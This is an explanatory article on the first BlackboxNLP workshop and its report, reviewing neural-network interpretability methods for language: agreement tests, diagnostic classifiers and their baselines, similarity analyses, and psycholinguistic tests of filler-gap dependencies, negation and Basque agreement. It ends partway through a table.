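# The report on the first BlackboxNLP workshop, by Afra Alishahi, Grzegorz Chrupała and Tal Linzen

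## What was the first BlackboxNLP workshop, and how does the report map its methods?

BlackboxNLP is a workshop on what neural networks for language have learned and how they work. It first met in Brussels on 1 November 2018 as part of EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Afra Alishahi, Grzegorz Chrupała and Tal Linzen organized the workshop and later wrote a short report on it, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019). The report sorts a selection of the workshop's studies by method and describes what the young field still lacked.

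### The problem and the basic terms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts gradually so that the output is right more often. By 2018, neural networks had become a central part of language and speech systems. They were more accurate than earlier systems but harder to understand. The earlier systems used features that people could recognize, such as a word's ending or its grammatical category. In their survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) point out that one could in theory look up how important each feature was to such a system, though they doubt how feasible this was for the more complicated ones. A network that goes straight from raw text to a final answer has no such list of features.

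A neural network turns each word, sentence or sound into a list of numbers, called a representation, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one. The numbers have no labels, so much of the research at the workshop tried to find out whether these lists contain anything a linguist would recognize, such as the difference between singular and plural.

Many of the networks studied at the workshop were language models, which learn without being given any rules of grammar. They predict the next word of a text by assigning a probability to every word in their vocabulary. Most of them were recurrent networks (RNNs), which process a sentence one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The LSTM and the GRU are two designs for that memory. In a Transformer, each position in the text draws directly on the others, through weights called attention, instead of carrying a memory forward. Today's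 large language models are Transformers, but the design was new in 2018, and Alishahi and colleagues discuss only two submissions that examined its inner workings.

### The agreement test

One experiment that comes up often in this literature tests whether a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural. The noun closest to the verb, "cabinet", is singular. Linguists call it an attractor, a noun that stands between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number. A network that matched the verb to the latest noun would choose "is". A researcher gives the model the words "The keys to the cabinet", and the model passes if it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is" as the next word.

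Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million such problems from Wikipedia. They first trained an LSTM directly to predict whether the coming verb was singular or plural, and it was wrong in only 0.83% of cases. This low error rate partly reflects how easy most of the sentences are, since the subject is usually close to the verb. Even versions of the network that received only the nouns of each sentence were wrong in just 4.2 to 4.5% of cases. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, however, the full network was wrong in about 6% of cases and the noun-only versions in 40% or more.

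Language models did much worse. The one that Linzen and colleagues trained scored below chance on the hardest sentences. A far larger model from Google, with just over a billion weights, chose the wrong verb form in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that a network does not learn this piece of grammar from predicting the next word alone.

Less than two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), again including Linzen, overturned this conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, using a stricter test in English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian. They worried that a network might get "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" right because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. So they replaced the content words of real sentences with random words of the same grammatical form, which produced prefixes such as "It stays the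 shuttle for honesty insurance and...", where meaning gives no help. In Italian, their LSTM language models chose the right form in 92.1% of the original sentences and 85.5% of the nonsense ones, compared with 94.5% and 88.4% for Italian speakers. English was the hardest language, at 81.0% and 74.1%, though its test set had only 41 original sentences.

On the 2016 test sentences, the language model of Gulordava and colleagues also came close to the network that Linzen and colleagues had trained for the task. It is less clear why it did so much better than the language models tested in 2016. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, found that LSTMs succeed if they have enough capacity, but the Google model already had plenty. Gulordava and colleagues pointed to careful tuning and left the details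 to later work. Whatever the reason, the 2016 failure was due to the particular networks tested rather than to language modelling itself, and other negative results from these tests may also reflect only the networks tested.

### The event and its organizers

The workshop drew more submissions than its organizers had expected. In the proceedings, *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP*, Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi (2018) counted 76 full papers and extended abstracts, but in the later report they give 75 and don't explain the difference. The final programme had eight oral presentations, 47 posters and three invited talks: Yoav Goldberg on understanding recurrent networks, Graham Neubig on learning with hidden linguistic structure, and Leila Wehbe on language in brains and in artificial networks. More than 600 people at EMNLP signed up. In the report, they date the workshop to October 2018,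 presumably because the conference opened on 31 October.

Alishahi came to the subject from research on human language acquisition, and a Tilburg University profile page gives computational models of that process as Alishahi's primary interest. According to the page, linguistic and psychological theories often stay at a high level, while a working model has to specify a mechanism, and researchers can compare its behaviour directly with that of humans. A neural network is awkward for this purpose because researchers still have to find out what its mechanism is.

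With Chrupała and others, Alishahi studied networks that learn about speech from its connection with images, somewhat as a child hears people talk about things it can see. In 2017 Alishahi, Marie Barking and Chrupała investigated where such a network encodes the sounds of speech. According to Belinkov and Glass, the researchers compared the network's representations of three speech sounds, A, B and X, to see whether X was closer to A or to B. They did this for different layers and found that the lower ones generally held more information about sounds. A year later, BlackboxNLP brought together work on this kind of question.

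Cambridge University Press published the report online on 31 July 2019. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen contributed equally and are listed alphabetically, with Alishahi as corresponding author.

### Four themes

Alishahi and colleagues saw four themes as dominant at the workshop.

| Theme | The question behind it | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the input | Which properties of the input does performance depend on? | Running parsers on text without punctuation |
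| Decoding information from representations | Does the network's internal state contain a given piece of information? | Predicting singular or plural from a language model's memory |
| More explainable architectures | Can a different design make the network's knowledge or output easier to follow? | Attention that gives most of the input a weight of zero |
| Simplified or formal languages | What can a type of network learn under controlled conditions? | Training networks to match opening and closing brackets |

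Decoding relies mostly on diagnostic classifiers, small models that learn to predict a chosen property from a network's representations. The report discusses them alongside saliency, which scores how much each part of the input influenced the output. It also discusses formal languages together with tests that use natural sentences, such as the agreement test. Many of these tests are in the style of psycholinguistics.

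### Changing the input

A simple way to learn what a system depends on is to remove part of its input. In *Nightmare at test time*, Søgaard, de Lhoneux and Augenstein (2018) did this with dependency parsers, programs that link each word of a sentence to the word it grammatically depends on. They ran three neural parsers and two older ones on newspaper text with and without punctuation. People read unpunctuated text without much trouble, but the best parser, UUParser, made about 60% more errors on it. Its score, the share of words with the right link and the right label, fell from 0.918 to 0.869.

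Søgaard and colleagues concluded that neural parsers tend to be more sensitive to punctuation than older ones, and Alishahi and colleagues repeat this finding, but it depends on whether one compares the relative increase in errors or the points lost. Errors rose by 42 to 60% for the neural parsers and by 37 to 40% for the older ones. However, the neural parsers mostly had fewer errors to begin with, so the same loss in points is a larger percentage increase. The neural parsers lost 4.5 to 5.4 points and the older ones 4.2 and 5.3, which is hardly a difference. UUParser also remained ahead of both older parsers when all three worked without punctuation. The numbers do support the conclusion that all five parsers relied heavily on commas and full stops.

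As a remedy, the researchers also tried a version of UUParser that ignored dots and commas from the start of training. It scored 0.898 regardless of changes to the punctuation. Ignoring these marks lowered the score by two points on clean text, but helped once the researchers removed punctuation or scattered more than a few extra marks through the sentences. Results on real informal writing were more mixed: the retrained parser beat the five standard ones on user reviews and on text about football, but not on Yahoo answers or Twitter.

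Søgaard and colleagues defend the approach with the philosopher John Dewey's distinction between finding patterns in existing data and changing the conditions to isolate one variable. They thought NLP had done too little of the second.

Another way to vary the input is to build a collection of test cases that each target one ability. The workshop's main example was the Diverse Natural Language Inference Collection (DNC). In natural language inference, a system receives two sentences, a context and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the context. In the popular datasets of the time, paid workers wrote whatever hypotheses occurred to them. Poliak, Haldar and colleagues (2018), in *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation*, objected that a high score on such data does not show which kinds of reasoning a system can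 do. On at least six datasets, a model that saw only the hypothesis did significantly better than always giving the most common answer, so it could predict some answers from the hypothesis's wording alone.

Poliak and colleagues instead recast texts that linguists had already annotated for particular phenomena, such as whether an event in a sentence took place. They kept each sentence as context and filled in a template for the hypothesis. For example, they paired "Find him before he finds the dog food" with "The finding did not happen", and the existing annotation supplied the answer, that the hypothesis follows from the context. Other items depend on a single construction. "Jo didn't remember that she ate" implies that Jo ate, while "Jo didn't remember to eat" implies that she didn't.

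The DNC contains 570,459 pairs from 13 datasets and covers seven phenomena. More than half the pairs test only what type of thing a name refers to, while 464 test how a system resolves gendered pronouns. With coverage this uneven, an overall score would not be very informative, so it is more useful to look at the parts separately. Poliak and colleagues also write that a system that does poorly lacks human-level understanding, but that doing well doesn't prove a system has it.

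*GLUE* (2018), by Alex Wang and colleagues, combined a benchmark with a diagnostic set. The benchmark ranks systems by their average score over a number of language tasks. The diagnostic set contains hand-picked inference pairs tagged for more than 30 phenomena, from word meaning to logic and world knowledge. Wang and colleagues meant it for analysing errors, not for ranking. Researchers can use it to compare two models on negation, for example, but not to compare one model's scores on negation and world knowledge, because the two groups of examples may not be equally hard. The benchmark dated quickly, and *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) already lists a reissue of GLUE with different, harder tasks.

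### Networks that are easier to explain

Other researchers at the workshop changed the network itself instead of the input, so that there would be less to decipher afterwards.

Neubig's invited talk presented one way to do this, using latent variables. These are quantities inside the network whose form the designer fixes in advance, but whose values the training data need not supply. In a model by Chunting Zhou and Neubig, which transforms one sequence into another, some of the variables are discrete and represent properties such as tense, person and part of speech, while a continuous one represents the basic word. A related model by Pengcheng Yin and colleagues, which turns sentences into representations of their meaning, uses tree-shaped latent variables. Because the designer has given each variable a role, a researcher knows where to look for a property such as tense. According to Alishahi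 and colleagues, the variables also improved performance on the tasks themselves.

Sparse representations are another option. Ordinary attention gives every input word some weight, however small, which makes it hard to tell which words mattered. Ben Peters, Vlad Niculae and André Martins proposed techniques that set most of these weights to exactly zero, so that the remaining ones show which part of the input the model used. Valentin Trifonov and colleagues applied similar techniques to representations of whole sentences.

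Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, translated a trained network into if-then rules in three steps. The network sorted newsgroup posts into four topics: space, medicine, electronics and cryptography.

1. For each post, they computed how much a tiny change in each word's value would change the score of the topic that the network had chosen. This is the gradient S = ∂o/∂i, where o is the score and i the word's value.
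2. They multiplied each gradient by the word's value and kept only the sign: 1 if the word spoke for the chosen topic, −1 if it spoke against it, and 0, in practice, if it was absent. They kept the 1,000 most informative words.
3. They ran a standard rule-learning program on these signs, with the network's own decisions as the answers to reproduce.

Some of the rules are unsurprising. The rule that the topic is electronics if "circuit" counts in favour held in all 32 cases, and "orbit" indicated space in all 29. Others are stranger, such as a long rule that assigns a post to electronics partly because "medication" and "key" are missing. This suggests that the network works by elimination when it has no clear signal.

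The rules matched the network's decisions with an F-score of 0.80, which combines a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.69. A rule that applied was therefore nearly always right, but the rules missed almost a third of the decisions. The results varied considerably with the settings of the rule-learning program, and Sushil and colleagues reported the best run. In the runs that scored almost as well, only 50 to 79% of the rules, depending on the topic, were identical to those in the chosen set, though the classifications agreed in 94 to 97% of cases. Since several different lists describe the network about equally well, it would be rash to take any one of them as its actual reasoning. The rules also can't replace the network, because the signs they use come from its gradients. Alishahi and colleagues classify the study under explainable architectures, although its network is an ordinary one.

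### Where adversarial examples belong

Adversarial examples are not among the workshop report's themes, although summaries of it sometimes add them. Belinkov and Glass give them a section in their survey and define the task as finding, for an input x that a network f labels correctly, an altered input x′ as close as possible to x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x). This is fairly straightforward with images, because one can change each pixel imperceptibly, but harder with text, because words are discrete. The punctuation study is similar, but it applied the same fixed changes to every sentence instead of searching for the one that would fool a given parser.

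The report and Belinkov and Glass's survey overlap most on decoding linguistic information and on special test sets, which Belinkov and Glass call challenge sets. The survey has separate sections on visualization and on explaining individual predictions, but only a paragraph on formal languages, under "other methods". Formal languages and explainable architectures are two of the report's four main themes, and the survey has no section on the latter. These differences are partly due to scope. Belinkov and Glass reviewed a whole literature, including the work on attacks that had come from computer vision, while Alishahi and colleagues sorted the work from one workshop, whose call had gone out to linguists and psychologists as well as engineers.

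## Can a second model reveal what a network has learned?

To pass the agreement test, a language model has to keep track of whether the subject was singular or plural until it reaches the verb. The test doesn't show where the network stores this information or in what form. Researchers often look for it with a second model, called a diagnostic classifier. In this case, the classifier uses the first model's representations to predict "singular" or "plural". Alishahi and colleagues list three other names for the technique: auxiliary task, probing and decoding.

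### How a diagnostic classifier works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on a set of sentences and save its representation at each word.
3. Label every saved representation with the property of interest, here the number of the subject.
4. Train a small classifier to predict the labels from the representations.
5. Test the classifier on representations from sentences it has not seen.

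If the classifier does clearly better than guessing, researchers usually conclude that the representations encode the property.

The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each number in the representation h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

P(plural | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training sets only the weights w and the constant b. For a representation of 650 numbers, that makes 651 values, which limits how much the classifier can work out by itself. Some researchers use classifiers with a hidden layer, which can find patterns that a linear classifier misses but can also learn more of the task themselves.

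### Following the subject's number through an LSTM

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), which won the workshop's best paper award, used this technique to study agreement in the English language model of Gulordava and colleagues, a two-layer LSTM with 650 units. Each layer of an LSTM has a hidden state, a memory cell, and three gates that control what enters, stays in and leaves the cell. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of the ten components in the two layers, using 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb.

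They tested the classifiers separately on sentences where the language model preferred the correct verb and on sentences where it preferred the wrong one. For the hidden state of the second layer, the average accuracy was 0.90 on the sentences the model got right and 0.62 on those it got wrong. In the first layer, the figures were 0.74 and 0.57. Guessing would give 0.5. The classifiers therefore tended to fail where the model failed. This is consistent with both depending on the same information but doesn't prove it, since some sentences may be hard for both.

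These classifiers were trained on all the words of a sentence together. They did best at the subject and the verb and worse in between, although the model has to retain the number across those words. Giulianelli and colleagues suspected that the number was still there in a different form, so they trained new classifiers, each on a single position in the sentence, and tested each one on all the other positions too. A classifier trained at the subject did poorly elsewhere, while those trained on the words in between worked fairly well on one another's positions. The LSTM seems to represent the number in one way just after reading the subject and in another, more stable way until it reaches the verb.

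The position-by-position test also showed where errors began. In sentences that the model got wrong, the classifier's accuracy was already lower at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor appeared, and it fell below chance after the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues took this to mean that the states no longer contained the subject's number. But a classifier that scores below chance on a two-way choice picks the wrong number more often than the right one, so it seems more likely that the attractor's number had replaced the subject's.

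### Nudging the network

A classifier can be accurate even if the network doesn't use the information it detects, so Giulianelli and colleagues tried an intervention. They paused the LSTM just after it had read the subject and used the classifiers to predict the verb's number from the hidden states and memory cells. Then they shifted these representations slightly to move the predictions towards the correct answer, and let the LSTM process the rest of the sentence as usual.

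For a linear classifier trained in the standard way, the shift is

h′ = h + η (y − p) w

where p is the predicted probability of "plural", y is 1 if the correct answer is plural and 0 if it is singular, and η is the step size, which they set to 0.5.

A made-up representation with two numbers shows the effect. Let h = (0.2, −0.4), w = (1, 2) and b = 0, and let the correct answer be plural. The weighted sum is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which gives plural a probability of 0.35, so the classifier predicts singular. The error y − p is 0.65, and half of that is about 0.32. Adding 0.32 times the weights moves the representation to about (0.52, 0.25). The new sum is 1.01, and the probability of plural rises to 0.73.

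In the real model, the intervention raised accuracy on the agreement test from 78.1% to 85.4% for the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% for the nonsense ones. There are only 41 original sentences, each with nine nonsense versions, so the gains amount to about three original sentences and 18 nonsense ones. In one example, "An official estimate issued in 2003...", the model had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". The intervention barely changed the probability of "suggests" but made "suggest" much less likely.

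The nudge provides evidence that the representations matter causally, because a change at the subject affected the choice of verb several words later. It depends on knowing the correct answer, so it cannot be used to improve a language model on new text. The gain was also limited to agreement. On a small corpus, Giulianelli and colleagues found no strong difference in how well the model predicted words overall, which they took as a sign that the intervention had done no damage. Alishahi and colleagues write that it improved results on "the language modeling task", which is too broad.

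The experiment would have been stronger if the researchers had also shifted the representations by the same amount in random directions. Without that comparison, it is harder to tell how much of the gain depended on the direction the classifiers found.

### Does the classifier do the learning?

The main objection to diagnostic classifiers is that a classifier with enough labelled examples may learn the task by itself. Zhang and Bowman (2018) show experimentally how serious this problem can be in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*.

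They wanted to know which kind of training gives a network the most grammatical information. They trained LSTMs on text from the same source to predict words, translate from English to German, predict neighbouring sentences, or reproduce their input. Diagnostic classifiers with one hidden layer of 1,000 units then predicted each word's part of speech, from a set of 45, and a much finer grammatical tag, from a set of 1,327. The finer tag describes how the word combines with its neighbours.

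Zhang and Bowman ran the same analysis on LSTMs with random weights as a baseline. A second baseline uses no network and gives each word its most frequent tag in the classifier's training data. Each row of the table shows the percentage of correct tags for the best trained model, which is always a language model that reads in both directions, and for the better of two untrained LSTMs.

| Task and classifier data | Best trained model | Untrained LSTM | Word's most frequent tag |
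|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, all data | 97.0 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech, 1% of data | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |
| Finer tags, all data | 93.1 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| Finer tags, 1% of data | 83.9 | 62.0 | 62.3 |

With all the data, the untrained networks came within about 3 points of the best model on parts of speech and 8 on the finer tags. They comfortably beat the word-based baseline, even though they had learned nothing about English. With 1% of the data, they fell clearly below that baseline on parts of speech and just below it on the finer tags.

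Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained networks preserved a scrambled record of the nearby words, and that a classifier with enough examples could memorize which combinations of words go with which tags. To check this, they trained classifiers to identify a word a few positions away from the current one. The classifiers did better with the untrained networks than with any of the trained ones.

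Alishahi and colleagues took these results as a warning that a successful classifier doesn't prove that the network has learned syntax, because the classifier itself may be "doing the learning". Zhang and Bowman were more favourable. Their classifiers identified neighbouring words less accurately from trained networks than from untrained ones but tagged words more accurately, so memorized word combinations could not explain the trained networks' advantage. The two conclusions are compatible, because a score of 97% is very little evidence about training unless it is compared with an untrained network's score. The difference between the scores also depends on the amount of data. For parts of speech, it was 3 points with all the data and 20 with 1%.

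Untrained networks also help explain differences between layers. In most of the trained models, parts of speech were easier to predict from the first layer than from the second. The untrained LSTMs showed the same pattern, so at least part of it comes from the design of the network rather than from training that put simple grammar in the lower layer.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check on the classifier itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and trained the classifier to predict these tags too. Since the tags mean nothing, the classifier can only memorize them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On representations from ELMo, an LSTM-based language model, a linear classifier scored 97.2% for real parts of speech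 and 71.2% for random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A classifier with a hidden layer was hardly better at the real task, at 97.3%, but far better at memorizing the random tags, at 92.8%, which reduced its selectivity to 4.5 points.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues objected that control tasks don't look much like language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible classifier only memorizes each word's tag. Researchers still use control tasks, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

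### Measuring similarity instead

Another response is to compare representations directly, without training a classifier on them. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018), presented at the workshop, uses this approach to find out when a language model learns different kinds of information. Saphra and Lopez trained separate LSTMs to predict the tag of the next word, such as its part of speech or the topic of the article it came from. They then measured how similar the language model's representations were to those of each tagging network. If the language model has learned about parts of speech, its representations should resemble those of a network trained to predict them.

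The numbers in the two networks don't correspond one to one, so the method compares weighted sums of them. It first drops the directions in which each set of representations varies least, keeping 99% of the variation. It then looks for a pair of weighted sums, one from each network, that correlate as strongly as possible, and repeats this for further pairs.

Similarity to the part-of-speech network was highest and settled early, while similarity to the topic network was lowest and took longest to stabilize. To establish what counts as high or low on this scale, Saphra and Lopez also compared two language models that differed only in their random starting weights. Their similarity was about 0.64, not 1, and taggers trained on shuffled labels still scored above zero. Saphra and Lopez concluded that diagnostic classifiers were unsuitable for this question because they produced nearly flat curves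 over the same training period, although the language model was changing considerably.

Alishahi's own research on speech ran into similar problems. In *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017) used a diagnostic classifier alongside the comparisons of sounds A, B and X. They averaged the activations of their image-and-speech network over the duration of each speech sound and trained a linear classifier to identify the sound. The classifier did best on the first two of the five recurrent layers and much worse on the raw sound features the network received as input. The A, B and X comparisons, which used whole syllables, showed a similar pattern. The distance measure picked the right syllable in 72% of cases for the input features, 84% for the second recurrent layer and 75% for the fifth.

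The researchers used several methods because they thought a single experiment "may be misleading", given how much the results depend on the choice of classifier or similarity measure. They did not run the analysis on an untrained network. Three years later, in *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) pointed out that earlier studies of speech sounds, including this one, lacked that baseline, and examined what difference it made.

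They compared diagnostic classifiers with representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience. It works with pairs of items. For each pair of utterances, one computes how similar the network's representations are, and separately how similar the sequences of speech sounds are:

similarity(a, b) = 1 − (number of edits needed to turn a into b) / (length of the longer sequence)

The words "cat" and "cap" both have three sounds and differ in one, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The result is the correlation between similarity in sound and similarity in representation, which is positive if pairs that sound alike also tend to have similar representations. The basic method has nothing to train, so it can't memorize labels. But unlike a classifier, it can't ignore irrelevant information. Information about the speaker's voice, for example, would affect the similarities and could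 lower the correlation even if the speech sounds were perfectly recoverable.

Chrupała and colleagues applied both methods to trained and untrained versions of three speech networks. Two were built for speech recognition, one a Transformer and the other a recurrent network. The third was a recurrent network that matched speech with images. The researchers examined representations of a few milliseconds of sound and representations that combined information from a whole utterance.

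A classifier applied to single moments in the recurrent networks did almost as well on the untrained version as on the trained one. A likely reason is that a recurrent layer, even with random weights, mixes the current sound with what came just before, which can make speech sounds easier to tell apart. Part of the improvement that the 2017 study found between the input and the recurrent layers may therefore come from the network's design rather than from what it learned. The untrained Transformer, in which every position mixes with all the others, showed no such benefit from depth. Representational similarity analysis of single moments gave low correlations whether or not the network was trained.

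The results for whole utterances were much clearer, and both methods separated trained from untrained networks. Averaging over time had removed most of the useful information from the random recurrent networks. The researchers made three recommendations:

- Always run the analysis on an untrained network as well.
- Don't rely on a single method, even a popular one.
- Consider analysing whole utterances in addition to single moments.

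They noted that if they had used only the usual moment-by-moment classifier, they would have concluded that training had little effect on how recurrent networks encode speech sounds.

Researchers who use several methods, as advised, may get conflicting results. In *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language* (2021), Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues, including Alishahi and Chrupała, compared four measures on networks that replace each representation with the closest entry in a fixed list. In the network trained with images, lists of 512 or 1,024 entries matched speech sounds best when the researchers analysed whole utterances, but shorter lists did better when they compared very short stretches of speech. Chrupała's survey *Visually grounded models of spoken language* (2021) supports the broad finding that such networks encode speech sounds, but reports that studies differ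 on which layers do so best and how much of the information is present before training.

### Stricter baselines since 2025

Comparing a trained network with a single untrained one doesn't show how much of the difference is due to chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the untrained baseline into a statistical test. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis of the time, which did not correct for the large number of comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to respond.

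The test gives many randomized copies of a network the same analysis as the trained one. If k of B random networks score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. With only twenty, it can still be below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test need not take much computation.

The researchers tried it on BERT, a Transformer language model from 2018. Linear classifiers predicted from each layer whether a film review was positive or negative. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than the 100 randomized networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. The other layers may still contain the information. Much of it is already available from the individual words, and random layers preserve it, so the test measures what the trained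 layers add.

Some results hold up when trained layers are compared with random ones. Linear classifiers can predict the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. For the comparison, the researchers kept the trained word representations and randomized only the layers above them. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, but the final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones.

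*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, November 2026) uses a different kind of baseline, one that doesn't use the network's representations. Kazei studied language models with roughly 1.7 to 4 billion weights and trained linear classifiers on the representation just before the first word of an answer. The classifiers predicted whether the answer would be correct and whether the model would refuse or confidently give a wrong answer. A classifier's result counts only if it beats the strongest of four baselines, which use the wording of the question and, in some cases, labels for its topic and expected difficulty.

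A classifier trained on a model's representations could tell with 98.2% accuracy whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended. But most of those questions mention a year, and a classifier using the text alone reached 94 to 95%. For predicting whether an answer would be correct, the representations of Qwen3-1.7B added about 3 points or less on Kazei's main question set, which is within the noise. They added 7.4 points for telling refusals from wrong answers, and those of Gemma 2 2B added 16.3. The result for correctness doesn't hold for every model, since the representations of Llama 3.2 3B added 21 to 25 points on two other sets of questions.

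Kazei also changed the representations, as Giulianelli and colleagues had done, and included pushes of the same size in random directions. In Qwen3-1.7B, a push towards refusal almost as large as the representation itself made 97% of previously wrong answers start with words typical of refusals, such as "As of", but only 30% became actual refusals. Random pushes up to that size had no comparable effect. Predictive accuracy did not always match causal influence. One of the classifiers separated refusals from wrong answers as well as any other, yet pushing along its direction changed the model's first word least.

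## What did the workshop borrow from linguistics and cognitive science?

Many studies at the workshop looked only at what a network did with carefully chosen sentences, and not at the internal representations that diagnostic classifiers and interventions work on. This approach comes from psycholinguistics, the experimental study of how people process language. Psycholinguists can't observe a person's grammar directly in the brain, so they write sentences that differ in one respect and measure how reading times or answers change. With a language model, researchers can use the probability it gives each word in place of reading time.

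Most ordinary sentences can't show whether a network has learned a grammatical rule, because the network can also get them right with a shortcut. The test needs sentences where the shortcut and the rule give different answers, such as those with attractors in the agreement test.

### Surprisal and missing words

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is under a language model. It is the negative logarithm of the word's probability:

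S(word) = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. People tend to have more difficulty with high-surprisal words.

In *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018) used surprisal to study sentences with a missing word. In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", nothing follows "devoured", although the verb needs an object. Linguists call the missing object's place a gap and the word "what" its filler. A gap without a filler is a grammatical mistake. Wilcox and colleagues compared four versions of the sentence, with or without a question word and with or without a gap. This table gives made-up surprisals for the word "at".

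| Version | Sentence | Surprisal of "at" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No question word, no gap | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | 2 bits |
| 2. Question word, no gap | I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | 3 bits |
| 3. No question word, gap | I know that the lion devoured at sunrise | 9 bits |
| 4. Question word, gap | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise | 4 bits |

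If a model has learned the connection, "what" should raise the surprisal when the object is present and lower it when the object is missing. The measure combines both effects:

(S₂ − S₁) − (S₄ − S₃) = (3 − 2) − (4 − 9) = 6 bits

A result of zero would mean the model had not linked the question word to the gap. Comparing only versions 3 and 4 wouldn't be enough, because "what" might make "at" more likely for some unrelated reason. That effect would also appear in versions 1 and 2, so the subtraction removes it.

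Wilcox and colleagues tested the Google model and the LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues, both of which also appeared in the agreement test. Both models scored clearly above zero for gaps in three positions. A simple model that predicts each word from at most the four words before it scored exactly zero. Adding up to 12 words between the filler and the gap made little consistent difference.

Grammar also forbids gaps in certain places, called islands. One can't say "I know what Ann slept after Bill ate", even though Ann could have slept after Bill ate something. In most of the islands the researchers tested, the link between question word and gap was significantly weaker, as it should be. But neither model learned that a gap can't be inside a phrase attached to the subject, as in "I know who the painting by fetched a high price". The Google model had ten times as much training data as the other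 but was no more human-like overall. Wilcox and colleagues counted any significant weakening as learning, a generous standard, since some of the link often remained.

Linguists have long cited islands when arguing that children must be born with knowledge of grammar. These networks had no obvious built-in preference for hierarchical structure and still learned some of the island restrictions, though from far more words than a child hears.

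A weaker link inside an island could also mean that the network has trouble carrying any information into such a clause. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) tested this with expectations about gender, and the networks carried some of them into islands. The weakening therefore seems specific to gaps. The same study added more kinds of island, with mixed results. Researchers still use the design, but *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) also analyses sentences with and without gaps separately. This is useful because a large effect in one set can make the combined score positive even if the other shows no effect.

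### Words that need a "not"

The word "any" needs a suitable context, which "not" provides, so it is fine in "Bill did not buy any books" but wrong in "Bill did buy any books". In *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, Jumelet and Hupkes (2018) took about 112,000 sentences of this kind from a corpus of books and removed or replaced the negative word. They compared the probabilities that Gulordava's LSTM gave to the two versions.

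The model strongly preferred the originals, but this alone is little evidence of how it handles "any". Even without "any", the original wording was more probable than the rewritten one in 92.7% of cases, so deleting "not" often produces an odd sentence. A better test is to compare "any" with "some" in the rewritten sentence. The model preferred "any" in fewer than a fifth of these cases, which shows that its preference depended on the negation.

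The effect weakened as the distance between "not" and "any" grew. In almost half the sentences, the words were only two positions apart, so the overall result mostly reflects easy cases.

Jumelet and Hupkes also trained a linear diagnostic classifier to mark the stretch of each sentence in which "any" is allowed. It labelled 89.7% of words correctly from the LSTM's representations and 72.5% from a simple combination of word vectors. They did not compare the LSTM with an untrained one, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training.

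### Agreement in Basque

Basque verbs agree with up to three parts of the sentence, roughly the subject, direct object and indirect object, whereas English verbs agree only with the subject. Basque word order is also fairly free. In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018) hid a verb in each sentence and trained a bidirectional LSTM to predict whether each of the three parts was singular, plural or absent.

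The three parts correspond only roughly to the English ones. The ergative is the subject of a verb that takes an object, like "she" in "she sees them". The absolutive is either the object of such a verb, like "them", or the subject of a verb without an object, like "she" in "she sleeps". The dative is the indirect object.

| | All sentences | One verb, no ambiguous ending |
|---|---|---|
| Ergative | 87.1% | 92.6% |
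| Absolutive | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| Dative | 98.0% | 99.1% |

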